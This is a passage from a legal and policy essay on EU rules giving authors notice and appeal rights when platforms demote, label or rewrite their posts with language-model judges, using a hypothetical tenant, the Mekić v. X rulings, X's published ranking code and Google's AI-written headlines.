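| The ways to challenge the decision | "You can appeal here within six months, go to a dispute settlement body or go to court." |

The fourth row matters most to Mara because it reveals the mistake. Many real notices would only name the rule. That is arguably unlawful in a case like hers, since the statement must be as precise as reasonably possible and let her use her appeals effectively.

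Article 17 requires a platform to disclose its use of automated means, but the platform can comply by stating that software found the post and decided what to do with it. It need not disclose the model's name, its score, the threshold or the prompt. Husovec adds that software may also write the statement, and expects large platforms to do this.

The platform has to tell the author who reported a post only when strictly necessary. Suppose the landlord reports Mara's post for defamation. Mara can't defend herself without knowing whose reputation is at stake, so the platform should tell her. If a stranger reports the post as a threat, she can respond without knowing who reported it, and withholding the name protects the stranger from retaliation.

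A platform doesn't owe the author a statement in three cases. The first is when it has no contact details for the author. The second is when it is carrying out an official order that meets the DSA's requirements, because the author then gets an explanation under a different article. The third is when the material is "deceptive high-volume commercial content", an exception meant for spam. The material must be deceptive, high-volume and commercial to qualify. If a filter mistakes Mara's warning for spam, the platform still owes her a statement, because she isn't selling anything. Husovec notes that even mass-produced war propaganda would usually fall outside the exception.

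Leerssen (2023), in *An end to shadow banning*, finds it surprising that the content must be deceptive, since truthful adverts can be spam too and platforms can't easily check millions of them for accuracy. A new account also gets the same treatment as one with years of good behaviour. Leerssen suggests that lawmakers could separate the rights to notice, reasons and appeal, so that in difficult cases a platform would only have to tell the user that it had acted. He still thinks the law was right to err towards openness, because platforms now have to show why they need secrecy.

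### Mekić v. X

Danny Mekić, a Dutch privacy activist and legal academic, tested Article 17 weeks after it took effect for the largest platforms. On October 11, 2023, he posted on X about criticism of an EU plan to scan private chats for child abuse material. X's detection system flagged the Dutch word for child pornography and restricted his account. He no longer came up in search or as a suggestion when people typed his name, and his posts stopped reaching the timelines of people who didn't follow him. X did not tell him about the restriction, and he found out because other users couldn't find him.

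X lifted the restriction five days later, after a further review found that the post broke no rule, but did not tell him that either. When he emailed X, he got an automatic reply saying that a specialist might get back to him "in select cases". X's lawyers gave the first clear explanation in January 2024, when he was already suing.

Mekić represented himself in a European procedure for claims of up to €5,000. On July 5, 2024, the Amsterdam District Court (2024) ruled that X had breached both its contract with him and Article 17. X argued that Article 17 covers restrictions on specific items, and that it had restricted a whole account. The court replied that reducing an account's visibility reduces the visibility of everything in it. X also argued that it could not be expected to give explanations at such a scale. The court pointed out that the DSA puts heavier duties on large platforms, and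 that X had offered no evidence for its claim.

X's terms let it withdraw paid features at any time and for any reason, but the court held that this term was unfair to consumers and refused to apply it. Mekić won the $1.87 of his subscription fee that he had claimed.

Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, calls the Mekić ruling the first he knows of on Article 17 and shadow banning, which means restricting people without telling them. It is a clear precedent for Mara on demotion under a rule. But a lower court issued it, X admitted both the restriction and the mistake, and the software reacted to words rather than reading the post as a language model would. The court also did not have to decide what Mekić could have claimed if the restriction had been justified and only the notice had been missing.

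### Where she can appeal

Article 20 gives Mara a free internal appeal, which she can file electronically for six months after the platform informs her of the decision. Husovec reads it as letting her appeal even if she never received a statement of reasons. If so, a platform that demotes her secretly can't later reject her appeal as late, though she would first have to find out about the demotion. Small companies are exempt from this article, so a local forum might owe her reasons but no appeal.

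The landlord can also appeal if he reports the post and the platform leaves it up. Readers may even have some rights, because Article 17 refers to "affected" users of the service, which read literally could include people who can no longer find a post. Husovec thinks lawmakers probably did not intend this.

The platform may not decide appeals solely by automated means, and suitably qualified staff must supervise the decisions. A second model therefore can't decide Mara's appeal without a person checking the result. A model can still summarise the case, recommend an outcome and draft the reply. The DSA doesn't specify how much work the staff must do. Husovec argues that the platform must at least respond properly to the author's objections, and an employee who approves a hundred drafts an hour probably doesn't meet that standard.

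An appeal also has to let people explain themselves. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (October 2025) includes a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram did not allow users to challenge moderation decisions effectively. According to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*, this was because their appeals did not appear to let users add explanations or supporting evidence. Mara could not submit the voicemail in an appeal like that.

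Meta denied breaching the law, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta and TikTok found in breach of Digital Services Act*. After a preliminary finding, a company can reply and change its system. If the Commission upholds the finding, it can fine the company up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover, according to IRIS Merlin's *European Commission accuses Meta and TikTok*.

Platforms reversed about 30 percent of the decisions that users contested internally, according to Pingen (2026) in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. If Mara's internal appeal fails, Article 21 lets her go to a dispute settlement body, an independent organisation certified by a national regulator. This usually costs her little or nothing, and if she wins, the platform pays the body's fees. Husovec sees the fees as an incentive, since a platform that keeps losing has to keep paying them. The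 platform must take part in good faith but does not have to accept the result. Mara can also go to court.

Article 14 slightly limits a platform's freedom to rewrite its policy after losing an appeal. The platform must state its restrictions clearly, including its use of algorithms and human review, and enforce them diligently, objectively and proportionately, with regard to users' fundamental rights. If Mara's platform banned all quoted threats tomorrow, she could still argue that demoting a warning to tenants is disproportionate. Leerssen expects the published terms to be more useful in appeals than as a guide to what people may post, since no set of rules can cover every case.

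### An ordinary low rank

Everything so far assumes that the platform lowered the post because of its rule on threats. If the post ranks just as low because Mara's neighbours scroll past complaints about landlords, she has no rights under Article 17.

Some scholars doubt that demotion can be distinguished from ordinary ranking, because posts have no natural position in a feed from which to be demoted. Leerssen responds by looking at the order of steps in the ranking system. Facebook has described gathering candidate posts, scoring each for relevance, and then running "integrity processes" that can reduce the scores. Leerssen treats that later reduction as the demotion.

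Suppose Mara's post gets 40 points for relevance but loses half of them because a model labelled it a threat. A neighbour's lost-cat notice gets 20 points for relevance and keeps them all. The two posts rank equally, but only Mara is entitled to a statement of reasons. The platform has a record of the cut, so it can tell her about it. It would have more trouble telling her how many readers she lost, because early clicks affect how many people see a post later.

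In Husovec's view, a platform instead owes individual explanations when it changes its ranking system to target specific items, for example by importing a blacklist. If the change addresses a general problem, such as violent content, the platform owes only public disclosure. A platform could therefore argue that it owes Mara no individual explanation, because it demotes everything its model labels violent and did not target Mara's post specifically.

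Leerssen's line seems better for language model judges, because the model applies a written rule to a particular post and produces a decision about that post. Nearly all automated demotion applies general rules to individual posts, so if a rule's generality exempted a demotion, the law would cover little automated demotion even though it expressly mentions demotion.

"Borderline" content, which platforms rank lower even though it does not quite break their rules, is a harder case. A company could argue that Article 17 does not apply because such a post isn't incompatible with its terms. The best reply is that if Article 14 requires the terms to describe the platform's restrictions, they must describe this one, and a post that the platform ranks lower under its terms is one that the terms disfavor. Mekić's case doesn't settle the point, because X had suspected an actual violation.

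Even on Leerssen's account, a platform can make posts much less visible without demoting them. Facebook at first counted an "Angry" reaction as stronger engagement than a "Like", then found that it went along with low-quality content and disinformation, and cut its value to zero. Suppose a Like is worth one point and an Angry reaction five. After the change, a warning about a landlord with ten Likes and six Angry reactions falls from 40 points to 10. This is not a demotion on Leerssen's account, because nobody judged the post and no later process reduced its score. Leerssen worries that Article 17 may encourage platforms to move their most controversial measures into this initial scoring.

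Requiring a statement for every low rank would be hard to defend, for the same reasons that the Santa Clara Principles leave out recommendation systems. Authors would constantly get notices that other posts had seemed more interesting.

The DSA deals with ordinary ranking through general disclosure. Article 27 requires platforms to publish the main parameters of their recommendation systems and the reasons for their relative importance. Leerssen would also like a log of changes, so that an author whose traffic collapses could check whether the platform had altered the formula that week. Article 27 requires much less, and Mara would learn almost nothing from a description such as "we consider how people interact with posts".

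Platforms that offer a choice of ranking options must also make it easy to switch between them. DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026) describes how the digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram users had trouble finding, and permanently selecting, a feed that did not rely on profiling. After the Amsterdam District Court ruled in October 2025, Meta appealed but made the required changes for Dutch users in January 2026. This right lets readers choose a different feed, but it doesn't let an author find out why readers are not seeing her posts.

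### A rewritten headline

Suppose the platform leaves Mara's post where it was and includes it in a daily digest, where a model gives it the headline "Alder Street tenant: 'I'll burn you out'".

This is arguably a restriction on visibility. Husovec lists redacting content among the typical measures under Article 17. This headline leaves out the words "my landlord", on which the meaning depends, so someone who reads only the digest never sees them.

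The arguments against applying Article 17 are stronger. The platform acted because it wanted a short headline, not because her post was illegal or broke its terms. Husovec also places warnings and added context outside Article 17 unless the platform restricts the original at the same time, for instance by blurring a picture. A headline above an intact post looks more like a label than a deletion. Article 17 also protects information that the user provided, and the platform wrote the headline itself.

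Whether Mara can contest the edit probably depends on the platform's purpose. If the platform had rewritten her post to enforce its rule on threats, she would be entitled to a statement of reasons and an appeal. So European law protects her better when a platform changes her words because it objects to them than when it garbles them by accident, although the accident may do her more harm.

Article 17 applies to hosting services, and Husovec treats it as an open question whether a search engine hosts the links it displays. If it doesn't, a newspaper has no claim under that article when the search engine rewrites its headline, whatever the reason.

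Data protection law may help when the new words are about a person. Mara can demand the correction of inaccurate personal data, and a headline that falsely presents a recognisable tenant as an arsonist probably qualifies. A newspaper can't use that right against a headline that distorts its reporting on a topic such as interest rates.

### When a decision significantly affects its author

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such decisions when a contract requires them, the law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person bring in a human, give their side and contest the decision.

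Article 22 doesn't require the platform to have found a violation. In principle, it could therefore apply to an ordinary low ranking that Article 17 doesn't cover, if software alone made the decision and the harm was serious enough.

In a second case brought by Mekić, over access to his data, X argued that its decision was not "solely automated" because people had set the parameters of its detection system. The Amsterdam District Court (2024) rejected this on July 4, the day before the other ruling. It looked at whether a human took part in the decision to restrict him. A reviewer would need the authority to change the decision and would have to consider all the relevant information. NetChoice and CCIA's similar argument may work better in Texas, where the question is whose message the feed expresses rather than who looked at a particular user's case.

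In *SCHUFA* (2023), a lender had refused a loan based on a score from a German credit agency. The agency argued that it had only supplied information and that the lender had made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, because otherwise neither company might have to answer for it. By the same reasoning, a platform probably can't escape Article 22 by having a moderator routinely confirm the model's output. But *SCHUFA* involved two companies, and a court might find human involvement sufficient if the moderator sometimes disagrees with the model.

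Two courts have considered whether a social media restriction affects the author significantly enough. In Mekić's case, the Amsterdam court relied on his use of the account to promote himself professionally, which meant that reduced reach affected his work. It also pointed to the possible consequences if X reported him to an American child protection organisation, which might even include being refused entry to the United States. This second ground was hypothetical, because the court found later in the same ruling that there was no adequate evidence that X had reported him.

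The other case concerned Tom Vandendriessche, a Belgian politician whose Facebook page Meta had restricted in 2021. Stolle (2024), in *Belgian case regarding payment of damages for shadowbanning a politician by META*, explains that the Ghent Court of Appeal found that deleting individual posts and putting warnings on the page did not significantly affect him, but secretly reducing the page's reach did, because a politician needs to spread messages. He had no way to contest that reduction, and Meta did not show that a human was involved. The court awarded him about €27,000, partly for adverts he had bought to reach his own followers.

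Removal counted for less than demotion in this case, where a few posts were removed but a whole page was demoted for many months. Vandendriessche also said that the restriction had continued after 2021, since his reach had never recovered. Meta replied that it had reduced the distribution of social content across the platform that year, and the court was not persuaded that he was still under a sanction. A general change to ranking can therefore hide an individual restriction or be mistaken for one.

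Under these rulings, demoting one post by a private person is probably not significant enough. Mara isn't a politician, and her work doesn't depend on the local group. She would have a stronger case if the platform restricted her whole account, or if she ran a tenants' advice service through it. Her case would also be stronger if the platform mistook the threat for her own and reported her to the police. This is quite possible, because Article 18 of the DSA requires hosting services to report suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety.

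The significance test makes some sense for a right to human intervention, which costs money, but it is a poor test for whether to tell people what happened. Mekić could not have argued that his work had suffered if other users hadn't told him about the restriction. He was also a legal academic who knew what to ask for next.

When Article 22 does apply, the author can get more information than a DSA notice contains. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned a woman who was refused a phone contract after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had actually used her data to reach its result. A formula alone would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the outcome might be. A company that claims trade secrets must show the material to a court or regulator, which then weighs the company's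 interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal did this in Mekić's access case. The lower court had ordered X to hand over his data, including the log of actions taken on his account, or pay €4,000 a day. X released the log with large parts blacked out. The appeal judges reviewed the full version section by section, according to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026), and found most of X's reasons for secrecy too general. X couldn't explain, for example, how showing Mekić the content labels on his own account would help anyone get round its systems. The court let X withhold employees' names and the exact times of automated actions, since the times might show bots how fast X's defences respond.

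That ruling came on April 14, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered X to disclose user data*. The restriction had lasted five days, and it took Mekić two and a half years to reach this stage.

The Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. Its digital omnibus, a package of amendments from November 2025, would let a company rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the same decision. Meta had argued in Ghent that it needed automated enforcement to perform its contract with users and keep them safe, and the new wording would make that argument easier to make. The right to human intervention would remain. The proposal needs the approval of Parliament and the member states to become law, and it did not target the DSA's rules on reasons and appeals.

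### Advance warning for the media

News organisations, unlike Mara, get a chance to reply before the platform acts. Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act, which has applied since August 2025, lets them declare themselves to very large platforms. They must state, among other things, that they are editorially independent, follow recognised professional rules and don't publish AI-generated content without human review. Before such a platform suspends a declared outlet or makes its content less visible for breaking its terms, it must send its reasons and normally allow 24 hours for a reply. It must also give priority to complaints from these outlets.

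A Dublin newspaper that quoted the landlord's voicemail could point out the quotation marks before its story dropped in the ranking, whereas Mara, who reported the threat first, would hear about the mistake afterwards.

The privilege makes sense because news loses value quickly and an outlet with editors is accountable in ways that an anonymous account isn't. But a propaganda site can fill in a declaration too. The platform first decides which declarations to believe, and is supposed to ask a media regulator when in doubt. The 24-hour period could also leave a harmful story at full reach for a day, so the privilege doesn't cover illegal content or the measures that platforms take to protect children and reduce systemic risks.

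The privilege also has the same limit as Article 17, so an outlet gets no warning when its stories rank low because fewer people click on them. It does not apply when a search engine rewrites the outlet's headline, because it binds very large platforms but not search engines.

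## Notice and appeal when a feed demotes a post

European law entitles an author to reasons when a platform demotes her post under a rule, but not when the post ranks low because readers weren't interested. She usually can't tell which happened. X is the best place to study the difference because it is the only major social network that has published parts of its recommendation code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026).

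### How X ranks a post

X released the code for its current For You feed on January 20, 2026, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. The feed mixes posts from accounts the viewer follows with posts from strangers. A model called Phoenix estimates how likely this particular viewer is to like each post, reply to it, report it and so on. In the documentation for its May release, X (2026) gives the formula that combines these estimates:

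score = Σ (weight × probability of the action)

Likes and replies have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. Posts with higher scores rank higher.

Phoenix, which X describes as "Grok-based", predicts what viewers will do based on what they did before. X's engineers adapted its design from Grok-1, an early version of xAI's language model. Phoenix does not apply a written policy or return a verdict on a post, so it isn't a language model judge, although "Grok-based" could suggest that it is.

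JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of code that X released in August, gives some of the weights: 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and −234 for a report. The weights multiply the predicted probability of each action, not the number of times it happens, so rare actions need large weights to make any difference to the score. Some users overlooked this and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes (234 / 0.5). If the landlord's friends report Mara's post, this formula does not subtract 234 for each report, but the reports could still hurt her in other ways, for example by influencing moderation.

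### How X labels a post

The May release also included Grox, a separate service in which language models judge posts. It sorts posts by category, detects spam and helps enforce X's policies. According to the newsletter Machine Learning At Scale, Grox can load a post's author's recent posts and any quoted post, so its models may have more context than was available in the Bluesky test, which used single posts.

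Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Demoted, but not labelled*, by Clayton Bax, traces how the August code handles replies. In one process, a small Grok model rates a reply from 0 to 3, and a zero triggers a label that can limit the reply's reach. In a second process, which looks for coordinated spam, a language model flags suspicious replies in a thread, and fixed rules discard the weaker findings, such as a single flagged reply. The code for the second process refers to Gemma, Google's family of open models, so Grok may not do all the labelling.

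After Phoenix has ranked the posts, a visibility system uses the labels to decide whether to show each post, put a warning in front of it or drop it. According to JOPR, this system runs 26 extra checks when the viewer doesn't follow the author. Some of those checks use "high recall" spam labels, from a classifier that engineers tuned to catch as much spam as possible, even though this causes more false alarms. A viewer loses little when X wrongly hides a stranger's post, but Mara could lose a lot because her warning is meant for strangers who are looking for a flat.

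X did not publish the prompts that specify what Grox's models look for. According to a comment in the code, X left them out to reduce "gameability". X also released only a small demonstration version of Phoenix, and Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability* points out that nobody outside the company can check whether the published code matches what X runs. Wiedemann, in *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, argues that any political bias is now in the trained model, where people can't find it by reading the code. An outsider can therefore learn how X adds up a score, but not why Phoenix estimated a 4 percent chance that a neighbour would reply to Mara, or whether the prompts include an exception for people who report threats.

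### The same low rank from two causes

Suppose Mara posts her warning on X, where Tom and Priya both follow her. Tom often responds to posts about housing, and Priya is half as likely as Tom to interact with this one. The weights below are X's, but the probabilities are invented, and the real formula has dozens more terms.

| Action | Weight | Tom's probability | Tom's points | Priya's probability | Priya's points |
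|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.10 | 10% | 0.05 |
| Reply | 5 | 4% | 0.20 | 2% | 0.10 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 2% | 0.40 | 1% | 0.20 |
| Report | −234 | 0.05% | −0.12 | 0.025% | −0.06 |
| **Score** | | | **0.58** | | **0.29** |

Mara's warning scores 0.58 in Tom's feed, where three posts score higher, so it ranks fourth. Then a language model wrongly labels it a threat, and the platform halves its score for every viewer. Its score in Tom's feed drops to 0.29, which puts another 60 posts ahead of it and moves it to 64th. X keeps only the top 50 posts at this stage and shows about 35 of them, so Tom never sees the warning. If the competing posts in Priya's feed have the same scores as those in Tom's, Mara's post would have ranked 64th there even without the label.

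Mara loses both Tom and Priya as readers, but only Tom because of the judge. An appeal could correct the judge's label, but it wouldn't change Priya's low interest in landlords.

The halving is also invented, and X's actual penalties can be harsher. One spam label keeps a post out of recommendations for anyone who doesn't follow the author, and a reply that a model classifies as spam can get a ranking score of zero.

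Predictions of low interest can do harm. Phoenix only predicts that Priya will scroll past, and if the feed never shows her the post, she can't prove the prediction wrong. Predicted hostility also lowers a post's score. Tom's likely positive actions are worth 0.70 points, so a 0.3 percent chance that he would report the post is enough to cancel them. A model that overestimated how often people report complaints about landlords could push all such complaints far down the feed without checking any of them against a rule. Notifying each author would do little to fix this, because no individual post has received a ruling that its author could dispute. An auditor could find the pattern by comparing predictions with what viewers do when they see such posts.

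### Why authors can't prove a demotion

Restoring a removed post means putting it back online, but a demoted post has no neutral rank to return to. Mara's post was fourth in Tom's feed and 64th in Priya's before anyone penalised it.

She can't easily tell from her statistics whether a post was demoted. If her posts usually get 400 views and this one gets 60, a judge may have lowered it, or she may have posted during a football match. X's *About specific instances when a post's reach may be limited* lists other causes, including blocks and mutes, experiments and technical faults. Some of X's routine adjustments also look like punishment. JOPR found that an author's second post in the same feed keeps only 62.5 percent of its score, and that strangers' posts lose a quarter of theirs. The August code also has a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections that removes certain posts from recommendations.

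Leerssen identifies a demotion by looking for a reduction made after the platform has scored a post for relevance. That test would also count these routine cuts as demotions, since X makes several such reductions for reasons unrelated to the post's content. A workable definition must therefore also require a judgment about the particular post or its author.

Asking friends can also mislead an author. Mara's friends probably follow her, so they may see a post that X hides from everyone else. Galeazzi, Paudel and colleagues looked for altered visibility on X in a large-scale study, *Revealing The Secret Power*, but one author can't do research on that scale.

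X could work out the effect of a label fairly easily. Phoenix scores each post without reference to the others in the batch, so engineers can take the label off Mara's post, leave the other scores alone and count the feeds in which her post would have appeared. Suppose 1,000 people follow her, 300 in Tom's position and 700 in Priya's. The label kept the post from about 300 readers. That count is probably too low, because some of the 300 would have shared the post. But it separates the label's effect from low interest, and nobody has to define a neutral rank.

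### What X tells authors

Soon after buying Twitter (now X), Elon Musk promised software that would show users whether they had been shadowbanned, why, and how to appeal (Fortune, 2023). In 2023 the company announced that it would publicly label posts whose reach it had limited under its rules. Authors can appeal these labels, according to X's *Our range of enforcement options*. But that October, X restricted Danny Mekić's account without telling him.

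In August 2026 X began testing "Under the hood", a tool that lets some users download a list of the labels on their account and posts. According to Social Media Today, X's stated aim is to let users check whether a platform is holding their posts back.

Roboin Blog's *I tried X's official shadowban checker, "Under the hood"* (2026) includes the blogger's report for July, which shows that X labelled 2 of 383 posts as possible spam and hid them from recommendations to non-followers. The report doesn't identify the two posts, so the blogger could hardly appeal. X generated it on August 8, so someone whose post was labelled on July 1 would have waited 38 days for this information. X also limited the test to accounts at least a year old with ten or more posts in the month, and Mara may not post that often.

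Bax found another possible gap. X's code exempts government accounts, and others with a high internal reputation, from the label on suspicious replies, but it can still set the ranking score of their replies to zero. If "Under the hood" lists only labels, as X's description suggests, these users could lose reach without the report showing it, and only X knows how often this happens.

### When a platform should notify the author

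The simplest rule is to notify the author whenever a label lowers a post's score or hides it from some viewers. The platform already has a record of the label, and the author has a specific decision to dispute. Labels that only sort posts by topic wouldn't require notice, since they help a post find its readers. The rule should also cover a model that lowers the score without attaching a label, or a platform could avoid sending notices by not keeping labels.

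The blogger would have received two notices in a month of heavy posting, which is a bearable number, though one account is too few to estimate the average. People mostly get tired of alerts that interrupt them, and a platform can instead put a mark on the post that only its author sees.

A second possible trigger for notice is a set loss of reach, such as half the author's usual views. This works badly if the platform checks only the view count. Suppose an author writes 1,000 posts, a judge demotes 10 of them, and 9 of those 10 fall below half the usual reach. If a fifth of the other 990 also fall below half because nobody was interested, the author gets 207 notices, of which 198 are false alarms.

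The platform can avoid most of these errors by measuring the loss the label caused, as the count of readers like Tom does. But a threshold of 1,000 lost readers would never help Mara, who has only 1,000 followers, even if every possible tenant on Alder Street missed her warning. A percentage would treat small accounts more fairly. Loss of reach seems most useful for deciding which demotions deserve an immediate alert as well as a mark on the post.

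A platform could instead send a notice only after it has demoted the same account several times. This would reduce the number of notices and alert people who are losing a lot of reach, but it would also alert spammers. If the threshold is three demotions in a month, a spammer with 100 demoted adverts gets a notice, while the blogger with two mislabelled posts and Mara with one do not. Repeated demotion is better used to decide which accounts a person should check than to decide which owners to notify.

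X presumably chose monthly totals as a compromise because it fears that spammers will learn from notices, but the totals may hinder honest users more than spammers. A spammer with 20 old accounts can post a different version of an advert from each and read the next month's reports to see which versions X labelled. An ordinary author has one account with hundreds of unrelated posts, so a monthly total doesn't show which of them were labelled. The delay does slow spammers down, but a platform can get much of the same protection by withholding details only from accounts it has good reason to consider spammers.

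A private mark for every adverse judgment seems the best default, with an alert when the judgment loses the post a large share of its likely readers. Mara's mark could read, "We showed this post to fewer people because we read it as a threat by you."

### What an appeal can give back

A reviewer deciding Mara's appeal only has to determine whether she threatened anyone, not where her post should have ranked. If she didn't, the platform removes the label and lets Phoenix score the post like any other. Authors in the EU may also be able to take a dispute outside the company, since Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute settlement body, accepts disputes about demotion.

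By the time an appeal succeeds, the correction may be useless. X's feed filters out posts above a certain age, and the limit seems to depend on where in the system the post comes from. If Mara wins her appeal after her post has passed that limit, the feed will still filter it out.

When an appeal succeeds, a platform could treat the post as new on the day of the decision. According to JOPR, X can already lift a little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around the 15th or 16th place in a feed, to give it a chance of being read. A platform could reserve the same kind of place for posts it had wrongly demoted. The posts below would each move down one place, which would matter little if successful appeals are rare.

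### The Commission's inquiry into X

The European Commission opened a case against X in December 2023 and extended it on January 26, 2026 to examine how X manages the risks of its recommendation system, according to Onyx Digital Intelligence. As of early December, the Commission doesn't appear to have decided that part of the case.

In July the European Commission approved X's plan to correct breaches of the DSA, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). The breaches in the Commission's December 2025 decision concerned X's blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data, so the plan probably doesn't settle the question of the feed. A separate investigation, into sexualised images that people made with the Grok chatbot, was unfinished on December 3, when Vergnolle (2026) called it a "critical stress test" for the law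 in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok as a risk. If X can leave a chatbot built into its own service out of these reports, it might also leave out the models that label posts.

A ruling on the feed would address risks to the public, and Mara would not learn from it what happened to her post. The ruling could still help her if it led X to publish how often its labels are wrong. X already has some of the data. Bax found that the code counts how many replies the spam system flags and how often it skips a label because the account is exempt.

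### Google's demotion of news publishers

The Commission got faster results from Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, which limits how the largest technology companies may treat businesses that depend on them. In November 2025 it opened a case about Google's site reputation abuse policy, which targets pages that outsiders place on a well-known site to benefit from its search ranking. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday*, explains that news publishers objected because Google was also demoting their sponsored sections and affiliate reviews, which are ordinary sources of income.

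By May 2026, Google had offered changes to its site reputation abuse policy, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google May Adjust Its Site Reputation Abuse Policy For EU News Sites* (2026). It announced the final version on August 28. Since August 30, penalties that Google's reviewers impose under the policy have not affected searches by users in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). They still apply elsewhere, so a page's rank can depend on where the user is.

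A Commission spokesman welcomed what he called the "repeal" of the policy and said the Commission would monitor the new approach, according to Reuters' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026). The Commission doesn't seem to have formally closed the case, and a breach could still cost Google up to 10 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

Human reviewers imposed these penalties, so the case offers no evidence about how well language models judge content, but it does show the importance of notice. Google tells site owners when it imposes such a penalty, so publishers knew what had happened and whom to blame. Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) keeps those notices and the right to request reconsideration, and adds mediation for eligible sites that still disagree.

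Google's repeal of site reputation penalties in Europe may change less for publishers than it appears to. Google may now separate a disputed section from the rest of the site so that, over time, it ranks on its own. Rijo (2026), in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*, compares this to withdrawing a subsidy instead of imposing a penalty. For example, if a newspaper's coupon section earns 20 points on its own merits and 40 from the newspaper's reputation, separation would leave it with 20 points, compared with 30 under a penalty that halved its score. The publisher would be worse off, and it would have to argue about how much of its reputation the section deserved to share, which is harder to settle than whether the section broke a rule.

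## Notice and appeal when a model rewrites a headline or translation

Google can also leave a newspaper's story where it is but show it to readers under a headline that nobody at the newspaper wrote.

### Google's AI headlines

In December 2025 Google was testing AI-written headlines in Discover, a personalised feed of articles on many Android phones and in the Google app. The technology site Ars Technica had written that Valve's Steam Machine, a new games computer, "looks like a console, but don't expect it to be priced like one". Google showed the story as "Steam Machine price revealed", according to The Decoder's *Google AI rewrites news headlines for its Discover feed*. Valve had not announced a price. Engadget's *Google Discover is testing AI-generated headlines and they aren't good* reports that Google called the test "a small UI experiment for a subset of Discover users".

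In January 2026 Google reclassified its AI headlines as a feature, because it "performs well for user satisfaction". *Google won't stop replacing our news headlines with terrible AI* (Hollister, 2026) describes one that read "US reverses foreign drone ban" and linked to a story in which PCMag explained that this was false. The Commerce Department had dropped its plan to restrict imported drones only because another agency's action had made it redundant. PCMag had also warned its readers about misleading headlines on the subject.

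Google says it isn't rewriting headlines, and that each one is the title of an AI overview of a topic that several sites have covered. But the cards didn't look like overviews. Hollister found that they used publishers' pictures and were presented as publishers' stories, and CJR's *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO* (2026) observes that they often link to just one story. A reader could easily take the drone headline for PCMag's. Google did add the warning "Generated with AI, which can make mistakes", but 9to5Google's *Google Discover makes messy AI headlines a ‘feature’ because they ‘perform well’* found it behind a "See more" button.

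In March 2026 The Verge, where Hollister is an editor, reported a similar test in ordinary search results. One of its headlines had joked that the way Microsoft was renaming its Copilot products was typical of the company, and Google showed the story as "Copilot Changes: Marketing Teams at it Again". In another case, Google kept the name of a "cheat on everything" AI tool but dropped the reviewer's finding that the tool didn't help.

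For years, Google has replaced page titles in Search with other text from the page or from links to it. Search Engine Journal's *Google Tested AI Headlines In Discover. Now It’s Testing Them In Search* cites an analysis of more than 80,000 titles, which found that Google had changed 61 percent of them. In the new test, a model wrote the titles. Google said it wanted titles to match what people search for. None of the rewritten titles carried a label, and publishers had no way to opt out.

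Google called the Search test "small and narrow" and told CJR in April that it had no plans to roll the feature out. Publishers have some reason to doubt that, because the Discover test was also small about a month before it became a feature.

### What publishers could do by the end of 2026

On June 3, 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to let publishers keep their content out of its generative AI features. Google began testing a control for this the same day and was extending it worldwide by the end of August, according to *Google Search Console AI performance reports and Search generative AI control* (Schwartz, 2026). The main British duties took effect on December 3.

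Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* lists "AI Overviews in Discover" among the features the control covers. The control probably applies to Discover headlines, since Google calls each one the headline of an overview, but probably not to rewritten titles in ordinary search results.

Search Engine Journal explains that Google includes every site that doesn't opt out, and that a site that opts out also loses its links in those features. The opt-out control applied only to whole sites when it launched. The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* now requires a control for sections of a site, and from March 2027 for single pages. Changes generally take a few days to take effect, and by then most people who will see a news headline have already seen it.

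Some publishers asked for a complaints process to get misattributed content corrected. The CMA rejected this in its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) as more onerous than necessary, because Google might have to deal with complaints from a material fraction of the billions of websites in its index. The CMA pointed instead to Google's thumbs up and thumbs down buttons, which let publishers report a mistake but give them no right to a reply. It conceded that publishers can't see what Google collects through the buttons. In its *Interpretative Notes in Relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement*, the CMA does expect Google to explain how publishers can identify inaccurate attributions and how Google handles factual errors.

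A publisher also has to discover the mistake. Google's *Generative AI performance report (Discover)* describes a tool that shows site owners which of their pages appeared in AI features, in which countries and on which dates, but not the wording that appeared. PCMag could learn from it that thousands of people had seen its drone story, but not that the headline above the story was false.

Publishers may have even less to contest in future. *Google Wants Discover To Cover Topics No One Has Written About* (Southern, 2026) reports that an internal Google roadmap describes a Discover feed that could tell people about events no one has written about. Such an item would not misquote any publisher, so no publisher would have a reason to check it.

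### A mistranslated insult and a smoothed face

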